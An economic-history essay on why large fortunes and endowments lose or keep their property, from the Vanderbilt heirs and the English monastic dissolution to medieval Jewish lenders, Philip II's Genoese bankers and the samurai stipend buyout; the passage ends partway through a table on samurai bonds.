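The railroad and shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt was the richest man in the world when he died in 1877. His eldest son inherited $100 million, and the family had spent or lost most of it within 70 years. None of the 120 heirs at a 1973 family reunion was a millionaire. Haghani and White (2023), in *The Missing Billionaires*, calculate that if the heirs had held a broad mix of American stocks, spent 2% a year and paid their taxes, each living descendant would have more than $5 billion.

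Haghani and White make the same calculation for a more ordinary fortune. The 1900 census recorded about 4,000 American millionaires. According to TXK Today's retelling in *Where Are All the Billionaires?*, a family that had $5 million then, invested it in American shares and spent 2% a year should have 16 billionaire households among its descendants today. *The Missing Billionaires*, a summary from Haghani and White's firm, Elm Wealth, puts the total across all the wealthiest families of the time at tens of thousands of billionaire heirs. The two could not find one such heir on any current rich list. The world has fewer than 4,000 billionaires of any kind, Gioino (2026) reported in September in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*.

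Turning $5 million into $16 billion over about 122 years takes growth of almost 7% a year after spending and taxes. In the table, one assumption changes at a time and the heirs split the money equally.

| Assumption | Family's total wealth today | Each heir's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% spending, two children per heir (16 heirs) | $16 billion | $1 billion |
| 4% spending instead of 2% | $1.3 billion | $81 million |
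| One extra percentage point a year in taxes and fees | $4.7 billion | $293 million |
| Three children per heir (81 heirs) | $16 billion | $198 million |

Any one of these changes removes all 16 billionaires. The heirs are still rich in every row, and in the last row the family has lost nothing.

Haghani and White mostly blame poor decisions about how much to risk and how much to spend. Suppose a family keeps everything in one company, whose value is equally likely to rise by 50% or fall by 40% each year. The average yearly gain is 5%. But one good year and one bad year together leave 1.5 × 0.6, or 90% of the original sum, and after 25 of each the family has 7% of what it started with. A diversified portfolio that is equally likely to rise by 20% or fall by 10% each year also has an average gain of 5%, but after 25 good and 25 bad years it has grown almost sevenfold.

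The benchmark is somewhat generous, because it assumes the returns of the unusually successful American market, and investors in 1900 had no index funds. A fairer benchmark would predict fewer billionaires, but it would hardly explain why there are none.

Arnott and colleagues list ten ways in which fortunes shrink:

- low returns
- fees
- income and capital gains taxes
- bad investments
- gifts to charity
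- rising standards of living
- division among children
- estate taxes
- legal battles
- plain spending

If each of the ten items cost one percentage point a year, a 5% return would become a 5% loss, and the fortune would halve every 14 years. The equal weights are a guess and some of the items overlap, but none of them is seizure.

Taxes are the hardest of these to classify, because the state takes the money without compensation. A family taxed at the same rates as everyone equally rich still has courts and police to defend what remains, which a dispossessed landlord does not. But a high enough tax can take an estate as surely as confiscation, so a careful count would list heavy wealth and estate taxes separately.

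Many American fortunes therefore disappeared even though their protector survived. If most families that were noble in 1900 under a monarchy later overthrown are no longer rich, the revolution cannot be blamed for all of the losses, since spending, division among heirs and bad investments would have ended many of the fortunes anyway. To support the claim about protectors, a historian has to show how and when each family lost its property. This is easier for owners such as monasteries and colleges, which have no heirs to divide the property and are often forbidden to sell it.

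## Endowments: English monasteries and university colleges

An endowment is property whose income supports an institution. University colleges were a small fraction of the English bodies that held land in perpetuity in 1500, and most of the others lost their land within 50 years. Merton College, Oxford, has drawn rents since the 1260s, and people cite colleges like it as proof that an endowment can last 700 years.

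### Who held land in perpetuity

The monasteries were the richest of these bodies. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) counts 825 in England and Wales just before their suppression. Wealthy families had given them land in return for prayers, mostly in the two centuries after the Norman Conquest of 1066. The monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches together owned about a third of all land.

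A chantry was a smaller endowment that paid a priest to say masses for the dead. Hospitals mostly housed the poor and the old, and few provided much medical care. A "college" could be any community of priests with a shared endowment, and only some taught students.

In 1534 Henry VIII broke with the pope and made himself head of the English Church. A year later his officials valued the Church's possessions. An act of 1536 gave him the monasteries with incomes below £200 a year, and he pressed the rest to surrender, which the last did in 1540. The first Chantries Act, passed in December 1545, let him take any college, chantry or hospital he chose. It lapsed when he died in January 1547, but that December, under his son Edward VI, Parliament passed a similar act that abolished the chantries.

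| Kind of body | Number | How many kept their land |
|---|---|---|
| Monasteries, nunneries and friaries | 825 | None, though Henry refounded more than a dozen as cathedrals with some land |
| Chantries and free chapels | At least 2,374 | Very few |
| Colleges of priests outside the universities | At least 90 | A few, including Eton and Winchester |
| Hospitals and almshouses | 601 | About 310 |
| University colleges not run by monks | About 27 | All but two, which Henry merged into a new college |

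The hospital figures come from historian Marjorie McIntosh's count of closures between 1530 and 1559, in *Chronology and Distribution of Almshouse Foundations* (2017). The totals of 90 colleges and 2,374 chantries are traditional, and both appear in an early printed list whose text is on the website of Linguistic DNA, a project on the history of English. Christian History Institute's *Destroying the Monasteries* calls these totals almost certainly too low. The totals also count only the bodies the Crown took, so they leave out any that escaped.

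These rows total about 3,900 bodies, of which roughly 9% kept their land. The university colleges were less than 1% of the total. But this count gives a chantry with one priest the same weight as Westminster Abbey. It also omits several thousand parish churches, most of which kept the land that supported their priest. If they belong in the reference class, most endowed bodies survived.

Most of the land changed hands, however. Heldring and colleagues report that the Church and the Crown together held 25% to 35% of England's land in 1436 and only 5% to 10% in 1688. The share held by the gentry, the landowners below the nobility, rose from about 25% to 45–50%.

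Even a cohort that starts in 1500 leaves out earlier failures. Many medieval hospitals had decayed beyond use well before the Crown closed them. The historian W. K. Jordan thought that few chantries lasted much longer than a century, although evidence from York suggests he was too pessimistic. The royal surveys of 1546 and 1548 recorded each chantry's purpose, land and income, but they list none in three York parishes that had once had many.

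The Crown gave many monks and nuns pensions. These ended when the pensioner died, whereas the monastery's ownership of its land was meant to be permanent. The monasteries themselves received nothing, so their compensation ratio is zero.

A hospital's founding date can also obscure a seizure. St Bartholomew's in London was founded in 1123 and still treats patients, but the priory that originally ran it held the property for less than half of those 900 years before losing everything. According to Building History's *Divorcing faith and charity*, Henry VIII took the hospital, relented enough to keep it open, and soon handed it to the City of London. St Thomas's went to the City under Edward VI. History Today's *Bart's Hospital* describes the two as the only important general hospitals in England for nearly two centuries afterwards.

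### How the colleges escaped

The colleges had benefited from earlier closures of monasteries. Jesus College, Cambridge, took over a nunnery's property in 1496, and St John's received the lands of two more in the 1520s. Cardinal Wolsey, then Henry VIII's chief minister, closed about 20 monasteries to endow a college at Oxford and a school at Ipswich. After Wolsey fell from power in 1529, Henry seized both. The Ipswich school closed, but the Oxford college survived because Henry, a stronger protector than Wolsey, took it over as his own. It eventually became Christ Church.

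Crumb argues in *Thomas Cromwell and the English Universities* that the universities faced their greatest danger in the 1530s. Henry VIII's new taxes on the Church also applied to them, and royal inspectors arrived in 1535. Both universities lobbied against the taxes, and a 1536 act exempted them and introduced lecturers known as the king's readers. Cambridge also had to replace its patrons quickly. Henry executed its chancellor, Bishop John Fisher, in 1535, and the university chose Thomas Cromwell, the minister who was closing the monasteries. After Henry executed Cromwell in 1540, it chose Bishop Stephen Gardiner, another of the king's advisers.

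The better-known threat is the 1545 act, which covered colleges of every kind. In the traditional story, Cambridge scholars lobbied Queen Katherine Parr, who persuaded Henry to spare the universities and to found Trinity College as well. The historian Richard Rex disputes this in *The University of Cambridge and the Chantries Act of 1545* (2022). Rex's main evidence is the order of events:

1. By the summer of 1545, before Parliament passed the act, parts of the plan for Trinity and Christ Church were in place.
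2. On January 16, 1546, officials authorized separate letters to the two universities, while 24 commissions dealt with the counties.
3. Cambridge's surveyors were three of its own senior members, Matthew Parker, John Redman and William May.
4. On February 13 the university wrote to the king for help, about a month after he had appointed them.
5. On February 26 the queen replied that Henry would rather "advance learning" than destroy the colleges.

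The surveyors valued the 15 Cambridge colleges listed in The National Archives' description of their report. Parker later recalled Henry's surprise that so many people lived decently on so little land. A survey by county officials might have given Henry a less sympathetic account.

In its summary of Rex's research, the University of Cambridge attributes the choice of surveyors to supporters at court who acted without being asked. Two of the king's leading ministers, William Paget and Thomas Wriothesley, had studied at Cambridge under Gardiner's patronage. The university's accounts also record a gift of a large pike, a tench, a swan and some wine to two officials named North and Lee. Edward North ran the Court of Augmentations, the office that managed confiscated church land.

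The colleges were useful to the king as well. They trained clergy, lawyers and officials, and in 1530 both universities had supported his case for ending his first marriage. Monks mainly offered prayers, including prayers for the dead, which reformers considered worthless.

For 13 months the law allowed Henry to take any college he wanted, but Rex's evidence suggests he did not intend to close the universities. His choices still decided which colleges survived. He merged two old Cambridge colleges, King's Hall and Michaelhouse, into Trinity. Several monastic colleges at Oxford disappeared with their parent houses. The 1547 act exempted the remaining university colleges. When Parliament confirmed the universities' privileges in 1571, it cited Queen Elizabeth's love for them and the need to educate the young.

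Parliament also helped the colleges with inflation. An act of 1576 made them take at least a third of their rent in grain or its current market value, just as rising prices were eroding fixed money rents.

### Why rent collectors may be easier to dispossess

In *The Emergence of Strong Property Rights*, Rajan and Zingales (2003) argue that property is safer when its owner manages it much better than anyone else would, because a government that takes it loses the owner's skill. They argue that laws and constitutions cannot fully explain why some owners keep their property and others lose it, since a strong enough government can change or ignore them.

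Suppose an estate earns 100 a year whoever owns it. A king who seizes it gains 100 a year, and the owner cannot offer him more than that to be left alone. Suppose also that a skilled farmer earns 150 a year from land that would earn 100 for anyone else. The farmer can pay the king 110 a year in tax and keep 40, which leaves both better off than if the king took the land. The farmer's title is therefore more secure than the estate owner's, although most of the farmer's income goes to the king.

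Rajan and Zingales put the great medieval lords in the first group. Overseers ran their estates by custom, and another lord could have collected the same rents. "Property could simply not be secure when the owner was so replaceable," they write. Kings had to be careful as long as the lords had private armies, but the Tudor kings weakened those armies, and the growth of markets made them expensive to keep.

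Much of the land that the Crown confiscated from lords and monasteries and then sold went to the gentry, who were more useful than the previous owners. They farmed some of their land themselves, knew which tenants to choose, collected the king's taxes and ran the local courts. Rajan and Zingales argue that this made the gentry rich and hard to replace, and that Parliament let them act together. By the end of the seventeenth century, they had helped to remove two kings and force the Crown to accept limits on its power.

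The buyers of church land also shared an interest in keeping it. Henry wanted their support against Rome, and selling them monastic land gave them a reason to oppose any return to the pope's authority.

On this theory, money and bonds are the least secure kinds of property, because most holders have no special skill in making them productive. A government that seizes cash or stops paying its debts loses little except its reputation. What happened to domestic bondholders after 1914 fits this prediction well. Rajan and Zingales also cite the Knights Templar, a rich military order that Philip IV of France suppressed, as an example.

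### Testing the theory on monastic land

Rajan and Zingales say the monasteries held more than 30% of England's land by some estimates. This is probably too high, since Heldring and colleagues' estimate of a third also includes the land of cathedrals and parish churches. But by either figure, the dissolution was a large test of what happens when private buyers acquire land from institutions that could not sell it.

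Henry at first planned to keep the monastic lands and live on their income. He soon sold most of them, usually for 20 times their yearly income, to pay for war with France. Buyers often included the monasteries' own bailiffs and stewards, who already knew the land. In Hertfordshire, fewer than 10% of the leading gentry families of 1642 had been settled in the county before 1485.

Heldring and colleagues compared about 15,000 English parishes, with and without former monastic property. They used tax records to check that the two groups had been developing similarly before the dissolution. Afterwards, former monastic parishes were 35% more likely to have resident gentry. They also registered more agricultural patents and had higher wheat yields in the nineteenth century. These results support the view that the land became more productive under its new owners.

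The monks were not necessarily worse managers, however. After the Black Death, monasteries had resisted giving tenants permanent leases at fixed rents, so the buyers of their land could adjust rents and change tenants more easily. Only 13% of the 2,136 monastic tenancies with known terms were of this kind, compared with about a third of land in England as a whole. Heldring and colleagues attribute much of the later growth to the more flexible leases and to the freedom to buy and sell the land. Historians have also disputed whether the gentry farmed more efficiently than larger landowners.

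Higher yields are only indirect evidence about security. A more direct test came in 1553, when the Catholic Mary I became queen. She restored the pope's authority, but Parliament agreed to this only after assurances that the buyers of monastic land could keep it. Many members of Parliament owned such land. This supports Rajan and Zingales's argument about shared interests, but not necessarily their argument about skill, because courtiers who never farmed also kept their purchases.

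The great landowners are harder to fit into the theory. Heldring and colleagues find that the landowners' share of English land was fairly stable between 1436 and 1688, even though individual lords lost their estates. Pierce's survey of great estates found that the landowners' successors have also done well, considering that they lived largely on rent.

The colleges are another awkward case, since they let out their land much as the monasteries had. If the king had taken a college's farms, the tenants could have kept plowing and paid their rent to him, but he would have lost the education that the rents funded. An owner can therefore be valuable to a ruler for reasons unrelated to managing the property, so it is difficult to predict from passivity alone who will be dispossessed.

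Skilled owners can also lose everything when a ruler cares more about power than output. Rajan and Zingales give the example of the kulaks, the more prosperous Soviet peasants, whose land Stalin forced into collective farms in the 1920s and 1930s. Farm production fell enormously, but Stalin had removed a class that might have defended private property.

The evidence for the theory is therefore suggestive at best, which is consistent with the paper's subtitle, "Speculations from History". A more defensible version is that passive owners are easy to replace and so depend more on other protection, such as friends at court, votes in Parliament or a service the ruler wants.

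The monasteries' fall supports the claim about lost protectors if their protector was the pope, because Henry removed papal protection in 1534 and all 825 houses then lost their property. But the English Crown had also enforced their titles, and the Crown did not fall. The king himself took their land, much as governments have ruined the holders of their own bonds.

### Church land and charitable trusts elsewhere

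England's colleges look less typical beside the endowments of other countries. In November 1789 the French National Assembly put all the Church's property at the nation's disposal. Estimates of the Church's share of French land range from about 6% to 10%. The state promised to pay the clergy salaries instead, but stopped paying them within a few years. Rajan and Zingales think the sales of Church land strengthened the small French gentry and the richer peasants, as the Tudor sales had in England. In his 1801 peace with Napoleon, the pope agreed not to challenge the buyers' ownership.

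In 1793 the French revolutionaries also ordered the sale of college endowments and abolished the universities. The Sorbonne in Paris, which had opened as a college in the 1250s and was older than Merton, lost its medieval endowment, though its name has survived.

In Spain, governments sold the land of monasteries and other church bodies after 1836, and added the common lands of towns to the sales in 1855. A common estimate is that about 10 million hectares changed hands over the century, roughly a fifth of the country. Much of this was municipal land, so the figure overstates what the Church lost.

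A waqf is an Islamic endowment that permanently dedicates property to charity or to the founder's family, usually with a ban on selling it. In the early 1950s, Egyptian waqfs held around 600,000 acres, about a tenth of the country's farmland. The new military government abolished the family trusts, took over the management of most charitable ones and transferred their farmland to its land reform program.

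The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II brought major waqfs under a government ministry in 1826, and the Turkish republic replaced that ministry with a state directorate in 1924. Some estimates put the waqfs' share of Turkey's arable land in the 1920s as high as three-quarters, though that probably includes land on which a trust had only a right to collect taxes. Many of these trusts still exist in name, so a register of old foundations would count them as survivors even though officials decide how to spend their income.

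Many of these seizures happened quickly and hit a whole class of owners together. If 9% of the English bodies in the table survived from 1500 until today, the average loss rate is about 0.45% a year. But endowments were very safe for most of that time, and nearly all the losses came in the 12 years after 1536, when the rate was about 18% a year. The 3,900 bodies are also much weaker evidence than 3,900 independent cases would be, because two kings' governments decided what happened to most of them.

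Someone judging the security of endowments by their age in 1530 would have favored England's monasteries over the Oxford and Cambridge colleges. About 600 of the monasteries had opened in the century after 1066, before any of the colleges, and had survived civil wars, the Black Death and several changes of dynasty. Today's list of old endowments includes the colleges but omits the dissolved monasteries, so it gives the impression that age made the colleges safe.

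### The American tax on university endowments

American universities face a milder kind of taking. In 2017 Congress imposed a 1.4% tax on the investment income of private universities with at least $500,000 in endowment per student. In July 2025 it raised the top rates, starting with tax years that began after the end of that year:

| Endowment per student | Tax on investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
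| $750,000 to $2 million | 4% |
| Over $2 million | 8% |

If an endowment in the top group earns 8% a year and pays tax on the full return, the tax takes 0.64% of its value each year, up from 0.11% under the old rate. After 50 years the endowment would be about 26% smaller than without any tax, compared with 5% at the old rate. The real cost should be somewhat lower because most gains are not taxed until the university sells the investment.

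The annual cost is close to the 0.7% rate at which great English families lost their estates after 1873. But each university in the top group pays a small amount every year, whereas each English family either kept its estate or lost it. Universities can plan for the tax, challenge it in court and lobby against it. The House of Representatives voted for a top rate of 21%, the Senate reduced it to 8%, and the final law exempted institutions with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students.

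The universities still own their endowments, and the courts still enforce their titles. But this doesn't protect the endowments from higher taxes, and Congress raised the rate for the richest universities almost sixfold in eight years.

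## Lenders who depended on a ruler's protection

Most of the owners described so far had several kinds of protection at once, such as courts, votes and friends in government, so it is hard to say when they lost it. Jewish lenders in medieval England depended almost entirely on the king. He withdrew his protection on July 18, 1290, when he ordered every Jew to leave the country. Enough records survive to show roughly when the lenders lost their wealth, and most of it was gone decades before the expulsion.

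### Jewish lenders in England

The medieval Church forbade Christians to charge interest and punished open moneylenders more and more severely. By 1200 most Christian financiers in England had stopped lending on written bonds. Jews were exempt, and the crown barred them from most other business with Christians. Koyama (2010) reports in *The political economy of expulsion* that England had only 3,000 to 5,000 Jews among about 4 million people. Margolis argues in *Evidence that the Majority of Medieval English Jews were not Moneylenders* that most of them were not professional lenders. But a few became extremely rich. Aaron of Lincoln left about £100,000 when he died in 1186, and Henry II seized the estate.

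In 1190 a mob in York, led by local landowners who owed money to Jews, massacred the city's Jewish community and burned the records of their debts. Richard I lost revenue as a result, and in 1194 his government set up a system to protect it. Koyama explains how this system turned private loans into royal income:

1. Lenders had to register every loan, and officials kept a record of it in a locked chest. Two Christians and two Jews held the keys.
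2. If a borrower did not pay, royal officers could seize the borrower's land or goods.
3. The Church's ban and limits on where Jews could live kept competition low, so interest stayed high. The legal maximum was 2 pence per pound per week, or 43⅓% a year.
4. Officials could open the chests to find out what each lender was owed. The king then set a tax on the whole community, called a tallage, at whatever level he chose.

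In the 1230s a typical tallage was £3,000, and the king allowed several years for payment. Then Henry III went to war in France, and Parliament refused him new taxes. In 1241 he ordered a census of all Jews over the age of 12 and demanded £13,333. Aaron of York alone had to pay £3,591. In 1244, before the community had finished paying, Henry demanded another £40,000, and historians now think he collected most of both sums.

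To raise cash, lenders called in loans early and sold bonds cheaply to courtiers, who often wanted the land the borrowers had pledged. Many knights lost their estates this way and blamed the lenders as well as the king. Henry had forbidden the lenders to emigrate. When Elias of London fled with his own bonds, the king prosecuted him for having "thievishly carried off Our proper chattels".

The king's protection even made the lenders a target. During the civil war of 1264 to 1267, rebels killed Jews in several cities and broke open the chests, and some of the rebels owed money to the people they attacked, as Tolan notes in a history of the period.

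After the war, Parliament repeatedly asked for a ban on Jewish moneylending. Edward I agreed in the Statute of 1275 in return for a tax on wool exports. The statute left existing debts in force but banned new loans at interest. Jews were supposed to live by trade instead, but many trades remained closed to them, and some Jews kept lending.

In 1290 Edward needed money again. Members of Parliament doubted that he would keep a promise to suppress Jewish lending, since he had considered making it legal again five years earlier. On Koyama's account, he expelled the Jews because expulsion was the one commitment he could not easily reverse. Parliament granted him £116,346, the largest single tax any medieval English king received.

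The exiles could take only their movable goods. Edward gave the best of their houses to his supporters. He also took over £20,000 of unpaid loans but never collected most of the money. The exiles received no compensation for the houses or the loans.

By then there was not much left to take. *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (Veitch, 1986) quotes a rough estimate that all Jewish wealth in England came to no more than £6,000 in 1274. This is probably too low, since Edward found £20,000 of loans 16 years later. But even £20,000 is only a fifth of what Aaron of Lincoln had owned.

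The ruler took most of the lenders' property himself while he was still protecting it from everyone else. He abandoned them when they could no longer pay him much, so their loss of wealth helps to explain their loss of protection, as well as the reverse. Someone who knew only about 1290 would count this as a perfect example of owners who lost their protector first and their property afterward.

### Why a king would ruin lenders he could tax

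Historians have often attributed medieval confiscations to greedy or desperate kings. Veitch asked why anyone would deal with such a king, and treated the relationship as a self-enforcing agreement. Each side keeps its word only while it expects to gain more by continuing than by stopping, and an injured party can only end the relationship. The more the king would lose if the lending stopped, the safer the lender is. If another group can supply the money, the king loses little by robbing the first.

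Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, developed this into a comparison that a king could make each year. Let K be the lenders' capital, T the tax they pay each year, and r the yearly return the king could get from the capital if he seized it. He gains by seizing it when

r × K > T

Suppose the lenders have £10,000 and pay the king £1,500 a year in tax. If he could earn 10% a year on the money, seizing it would be worth £1,000 a year to him, so he does better by taxing them. If a war makes ready money worth 20% a year to him, seizing it would be worth £2,000 a year, and the lenders are in danger. They are also in danger in peacetime if competitors force them to cut their interest rates and they can pay only £800 a year.

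Barzel thinks competition from Italian bankers explains the change in how English kings treated Jewish lenders. Italians began lending in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century, and Henry's ruinous taxes began in about 1240. The dates fit, but Barzel calls the evidence "rather spotty". Koyama objects that the Italians lent to the king, the Church and a tiny elite, whereas Jews lent to knights and townspeople, so the Italians did not directly replace them. Edward did not owe the Jews money, so he was not trying to escape his own debts when he expelled them in 1290.

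Henry's wars are a simpler explanation for the 1240s, since they made immediate cash more valuable to him. Veitch's idea works better for 1275 and 1290, if the new source of finance was Parliament. Edward could raise far more from taxpayers than from a few thousand impoverished Jews, and the taxpayers' representatives wanted the lenders gone. The rise of Parliament made property safer for English landowners but less safe for Jews, who had no seats in it.

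### The Templars and the Italian bankers

Philip IV of France moved against two groups of lenders within 15 months. On the morning of July 22, 1306, soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in the country (Johnson and Koyama, 2019, *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking*). Philip expelled the Jews and kept their property. On October 13, 1307, his officers arrested the Knights Templar, an order of crusading monks who had become major lenders and looked after much of the French crown's money.

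The Templars had fortresses, trained soldiers and the protection of the pope, who was supposed to be beyond any king's reach. But their main purpose had largely disappeared in 1291, when the crusaders lost Acre, their last important city in the Holy Land. Most members in France ran farms and had never been knights. Pope Clement V complained about the arrests, then gave in and dissolved the order in 1312.

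Clement gave most of the land to a rival order, the Hospitallers, who had to pay the French king 200,000 livres. Philip therefore gained less than he might have hoped, but the Templars lost everything. Barzel points out that Italian bankers had become important in French finance before Philip turned on either the Jews or the Templars. His argument again rests on dates, and the French records are too thin to test it properly.

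The Italians were no safer in the long run. The Riccardi, a company from Lucca, collected the wool tax for Edward I from 1275 and lent him very large sums. When war broke out with France in 1294, they could not raise the money he wanted. Despite their almost 20 years of service, Edward took the wool tax away from them and seized their wool and the debts others owed them, which ended their role as royal bankers, according to VoxEU, an economics website.

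In the next century, the Bardi and Peruzzi companies of Florence paid for the opening campaigns of Edward III's war with France. Edward fell behind on his debts. The Peruzzi failed in 1343 and the Bardi in 1346. The Florentine chronicler Giovanni Villani, who had money in a related company, blamed Edward and claimed he owed the two firms about 1.5 million gold florins. Historians have since questioned that figure. The companies had also lost money in Italy. Edward meanwhile turned to English wool merchants, and ruined several of them as well.

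Chroniclers recorded the spectacular bankruptcies and mass arrests, and lenders who quietly made money from a king and retired are much harder to find.

### Persecutions in 936 cities

*Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, by Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, comes closer to a fair count because it includes communities that nobody attacked. They used the *Encyclopaedia Judaica* to find out when 936 European cities had a Jewish community between 1100 and 1800. In those cities they counted 821 expulsions and 545 violent attacks, a total of 1,366 persecutions.

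A community had about a 2% chance of persecution in any five-year period, or roughly one in three over a century. These figures could be somewhat too high, since an encyclopedia is more likely to mention a small community if something terrible happened there.

The three economists wanted to know what set off the persecutions. Cold summers ruined harvests, and hungry people or lords short of money might then turn on a vulnerable minority. The economists matched each city with estimates of its April-to-September temperatures, based on tree rings, ice cores, pollen and written records. When the previous five years had been a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the chance of persecution rose from about 2% to between 3% and 3.5%.

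Without the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497, it rose only to about 2.5%. The link was also weaker in yearly data, where it was not statistically significant under the strictest controls. Cold weather is still useful evidence because Jewish lenders could not have caused it, whereas a quarrel over debts might cause both the loss of protection and the loss of property.

The effect of cold weather was about twice as large in weak states. Anderson and colleagues judged strength by how long a territory had had its own government and how much of the land that government controlled. A drop of a third of a degree raised the risk by about 0.7 percentage points in the stronger states and 1.5 in the weaker ones. Neither legal limits on a ruler's power nor legal protection for capital made such a difference.

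In France, the crown was sometimes too weak to protect its lenders. It let Jews return in 1315 on condition that they lend money and pay taxes on it. Years of terrible harvests followed, and in 1320 a peasant movement known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles and then killed Jews across the south. The king was still in power and tried to defend his lenders, but massacres took place wherever he had little control.

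The next table uses the study's counts to calculate the rate of persecutions per year that a city had a Jewish community.

| Country | Persecutions per 1,000 community-years, 1100–1600 | After 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| England | 15.6 | 0 |
| France | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Germany | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Spain | 5.7 | No open communities |
| Italy | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Poland | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The link between cold weather and the persecution of Jews disappeared after 1600. Food markets were part of the reason, since a cold year raised wheat prices much less than before. But Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the change to stronger governments, which could put down riots and no longer relied on one small group for emergency money. Hatred of Jews did not noticeably decline. A strong state can also turn against the people it used to protect, as happened in the Holocaust.

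A minority's safety seems to have depended on its economic usefulness as well as on the strength of the state. In *Economic Shocks, Inter-Ethnic Complementarities and the Persecution of Minorities*, a study of the massacres that followed the Black Death, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017) argue that people had less reason to attack a minority whose work complemented their own than one that competed with them.

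### The bankers Philip II could not replace

Philip II of Spain was at war for nearly all of his reign, from 1556 to 1598, and suspended payments on his short-term debts four times. No court could make him pay, yet bankers kept lending to him and he kept settling with them. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth looked for the reason in 438 of his loan contracts from 1566 to 1600.

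Philip's armies needed regular pay, but his income was irregular. American silver supplied up to 40% of it in some years and almost nothing in others. Only a handful of bankers could advance enough money to cover the gaps and deliver it to Flanders or Lisbon, and those from Genoa provided about two-thirds of his short-term loans. They lent in overlapping partnerships, so each held assets that belonged to others in the group.

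In 1575 Philip stopped paying loans worth nearly twice his annual revenue. Some bankers negotiated with him separately, hoping he would exempt their old loans in return for new ones, but none reached a deal. A Genoese banker who lent during the boycott could have lost assets that his partners held. An outsider had to expect that Philip would soon default on the new loan too.

After two years without credit, Philip settled. He repaid an average of 62% of what he owed, in long-term bonds backed by new taxes, and the bankers lent to him again. His default of 1596 cost them 20%, and the two sides settled it in less than a year. The historian James Conklin argued that the bankers won in 1577 by refusing to transfer money to Flanders, where the unpaid Spanish army mutinied. Drelichman and Voth think the loss of credit mattered more.

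The interest was high enough to cover such losses. In July 1595, two brothers named Maluenda agreed to deliver 349,464 ducats to Lisbon in installments, and Philip promised to repay 379,920. Most of the difference was interest at 1% a month. A banker who kept 100 ducats on loan at that rate from 1566 to 1600, and earned nothing during three years of default, would have collected 372 ducats in interest and lost 58 in the two defaults, for a net gain of 314. The same money in royal bonds at the usual 7.14% would have earned 243.

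In *Serial defaults, serial profits* (2011), Drelichman and Voth traced the payments in each contract. When a clause was unclear, they chose the reading that was worse for the banker, and they still found that lending to Philip II was profitable overall. Alvarez Nogal and Chamley have questioned the estimated returns, and Drelichman and Voth replied in 2015.

The defaults may also have surprised the bankers less than they surprised later historians. Drelichman and Voth show in *Risk Sharing with the Monarch* (2011) that many of the loans already tied the amount or date of repayment to events such as the arrival of the silver fleet. In *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, they calculate that Philip could afford his debts over the long run and defaulted because he was temporarily short of cash.

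Henry III of England needed his Jewish lenders, probably as badly in 1241 as Philip II of Spain needed the Genoese in 1575. But when Henry demanded money, the lenders could neither refuse nor leave, and his sheriffs took those who did not pay to the Tower of London. The Genoese had less formal protection than the English lenders, but they were citizens of another state, kept much of their wealth outside Philip's reach, and could stop lending. The creditors of a modern government that hopes to borrow again can also stop lending.

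The Genoese bankers' safety still depended on having no rivals. Philip II's first two defaults had mainly hit German bankers, the Fuggers and Welsers, whom the Genoese then replaced. In 1627 his grandson, Philip IV, suspended payments to the Genoese after finding a group of Portuguese bankers willing to lend to him. This is the pattern Veitch describes, although more than 60 years passed before it happened to the Genoese.

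All these lenders worked for their income by judging borrowers, collecting debts and moving coins across Europe, which made them harder to replace than someone who lives on index fund shares. That person also can't cut off a company's funding by selling shares, because they only pass to another investor.

The holders of Philip's long-term bonds, called *juros*, were the lenders who most resembled modern rentiers. They could not organize a boycott, yet Philip kept paying them through all four defaults, except on bonds that bankers held as security. The Cortes, an assembly of Castilian cities, decided which taxes could back the bonds, and many Castilian families and institutions owned them.

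Some holders still suffered when the tax backing their bonds brought in too little. After a revolt in Granada wrecked the silk industry, bonds backed by the local silk tax sold for 40% to 50% below face value. In the seventeenth century, when the crown was poorer, Philip's successors repeatedly withheld part of the interest on the *juros*.

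## Former rulers and warriors living on guaranteed incomes

The Genoese bankers could punish a king who broke his word by refusing him the next loan. A ruler who has abdicated has no similar way to punish the new government, because he has already given up his power. Former rulers and hereditary warriors who gave up their power or duties for a promised income are therefore a closer comparison than any lender for owners who leave all the work and fighting to others.

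The best-known cases, in Japan, India and China, all ended badly for most of the people involved. That may be why they are well known, since historians have little to write about when a pension is paid on time for a century. The German princely houses did better after 1918, as did several other former rulers whose cases get less attention.

### Japan's samurai

Samurai families, about 5% or 6% of Japan's 30 million people, received hereditary rice stipends from their lords. In return, they fought when necessary and staffed the lords' governments. In 1868 several domains overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, in the emperor's name. The new central government abolished the domains in 1871 and took over the stipends. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a warrior class.

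The stipends rested on custom, and no court could enforce them. The officials who cut them were mostly samurai themselves. Nakamura reports in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* that the shogun's retainers had lost about 82% of their stipends by January 1870. A man with a mid-sized estate who followed the shogun's family into provincial exile was left with 10.8 koku of rice a year (a koku is about 180 liters), a cut of 94%. In the domains, samurai stipends fell by 44% on average before the central government took them over.

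*The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) reports that even after these cuts, stipends consumed a quarter to a third of government spending in the 1870s. In December 1873 the government taxed them at rates from 0.2% to 35%. It also offered to buy out holders of small hereditary stipends for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. It later extended the offer to larger stipends, and about 95,000 people accepted. Many were so poor that they spent the money at once.

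Some samurai had doubts about living on stipends. In *The Samurai Disestablished*, Sakeda and Akita describe Abei Iwane, who thought that anyone with an unearned income deprived others of their labor. When his governor tried to talk him out of giving up his stipend, he wrote an angry letter insisting on his right to give it up.

In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory for everyone who still received a stipend. It replaced each stipend with a bond worth a set number of years' income, and paid lower interest on the bonds of richer recipients.

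| Yearly stipend | Recipients | Bond's value in years of stipend | Interest rate | Interest as a share of the stipend after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 46–74% |
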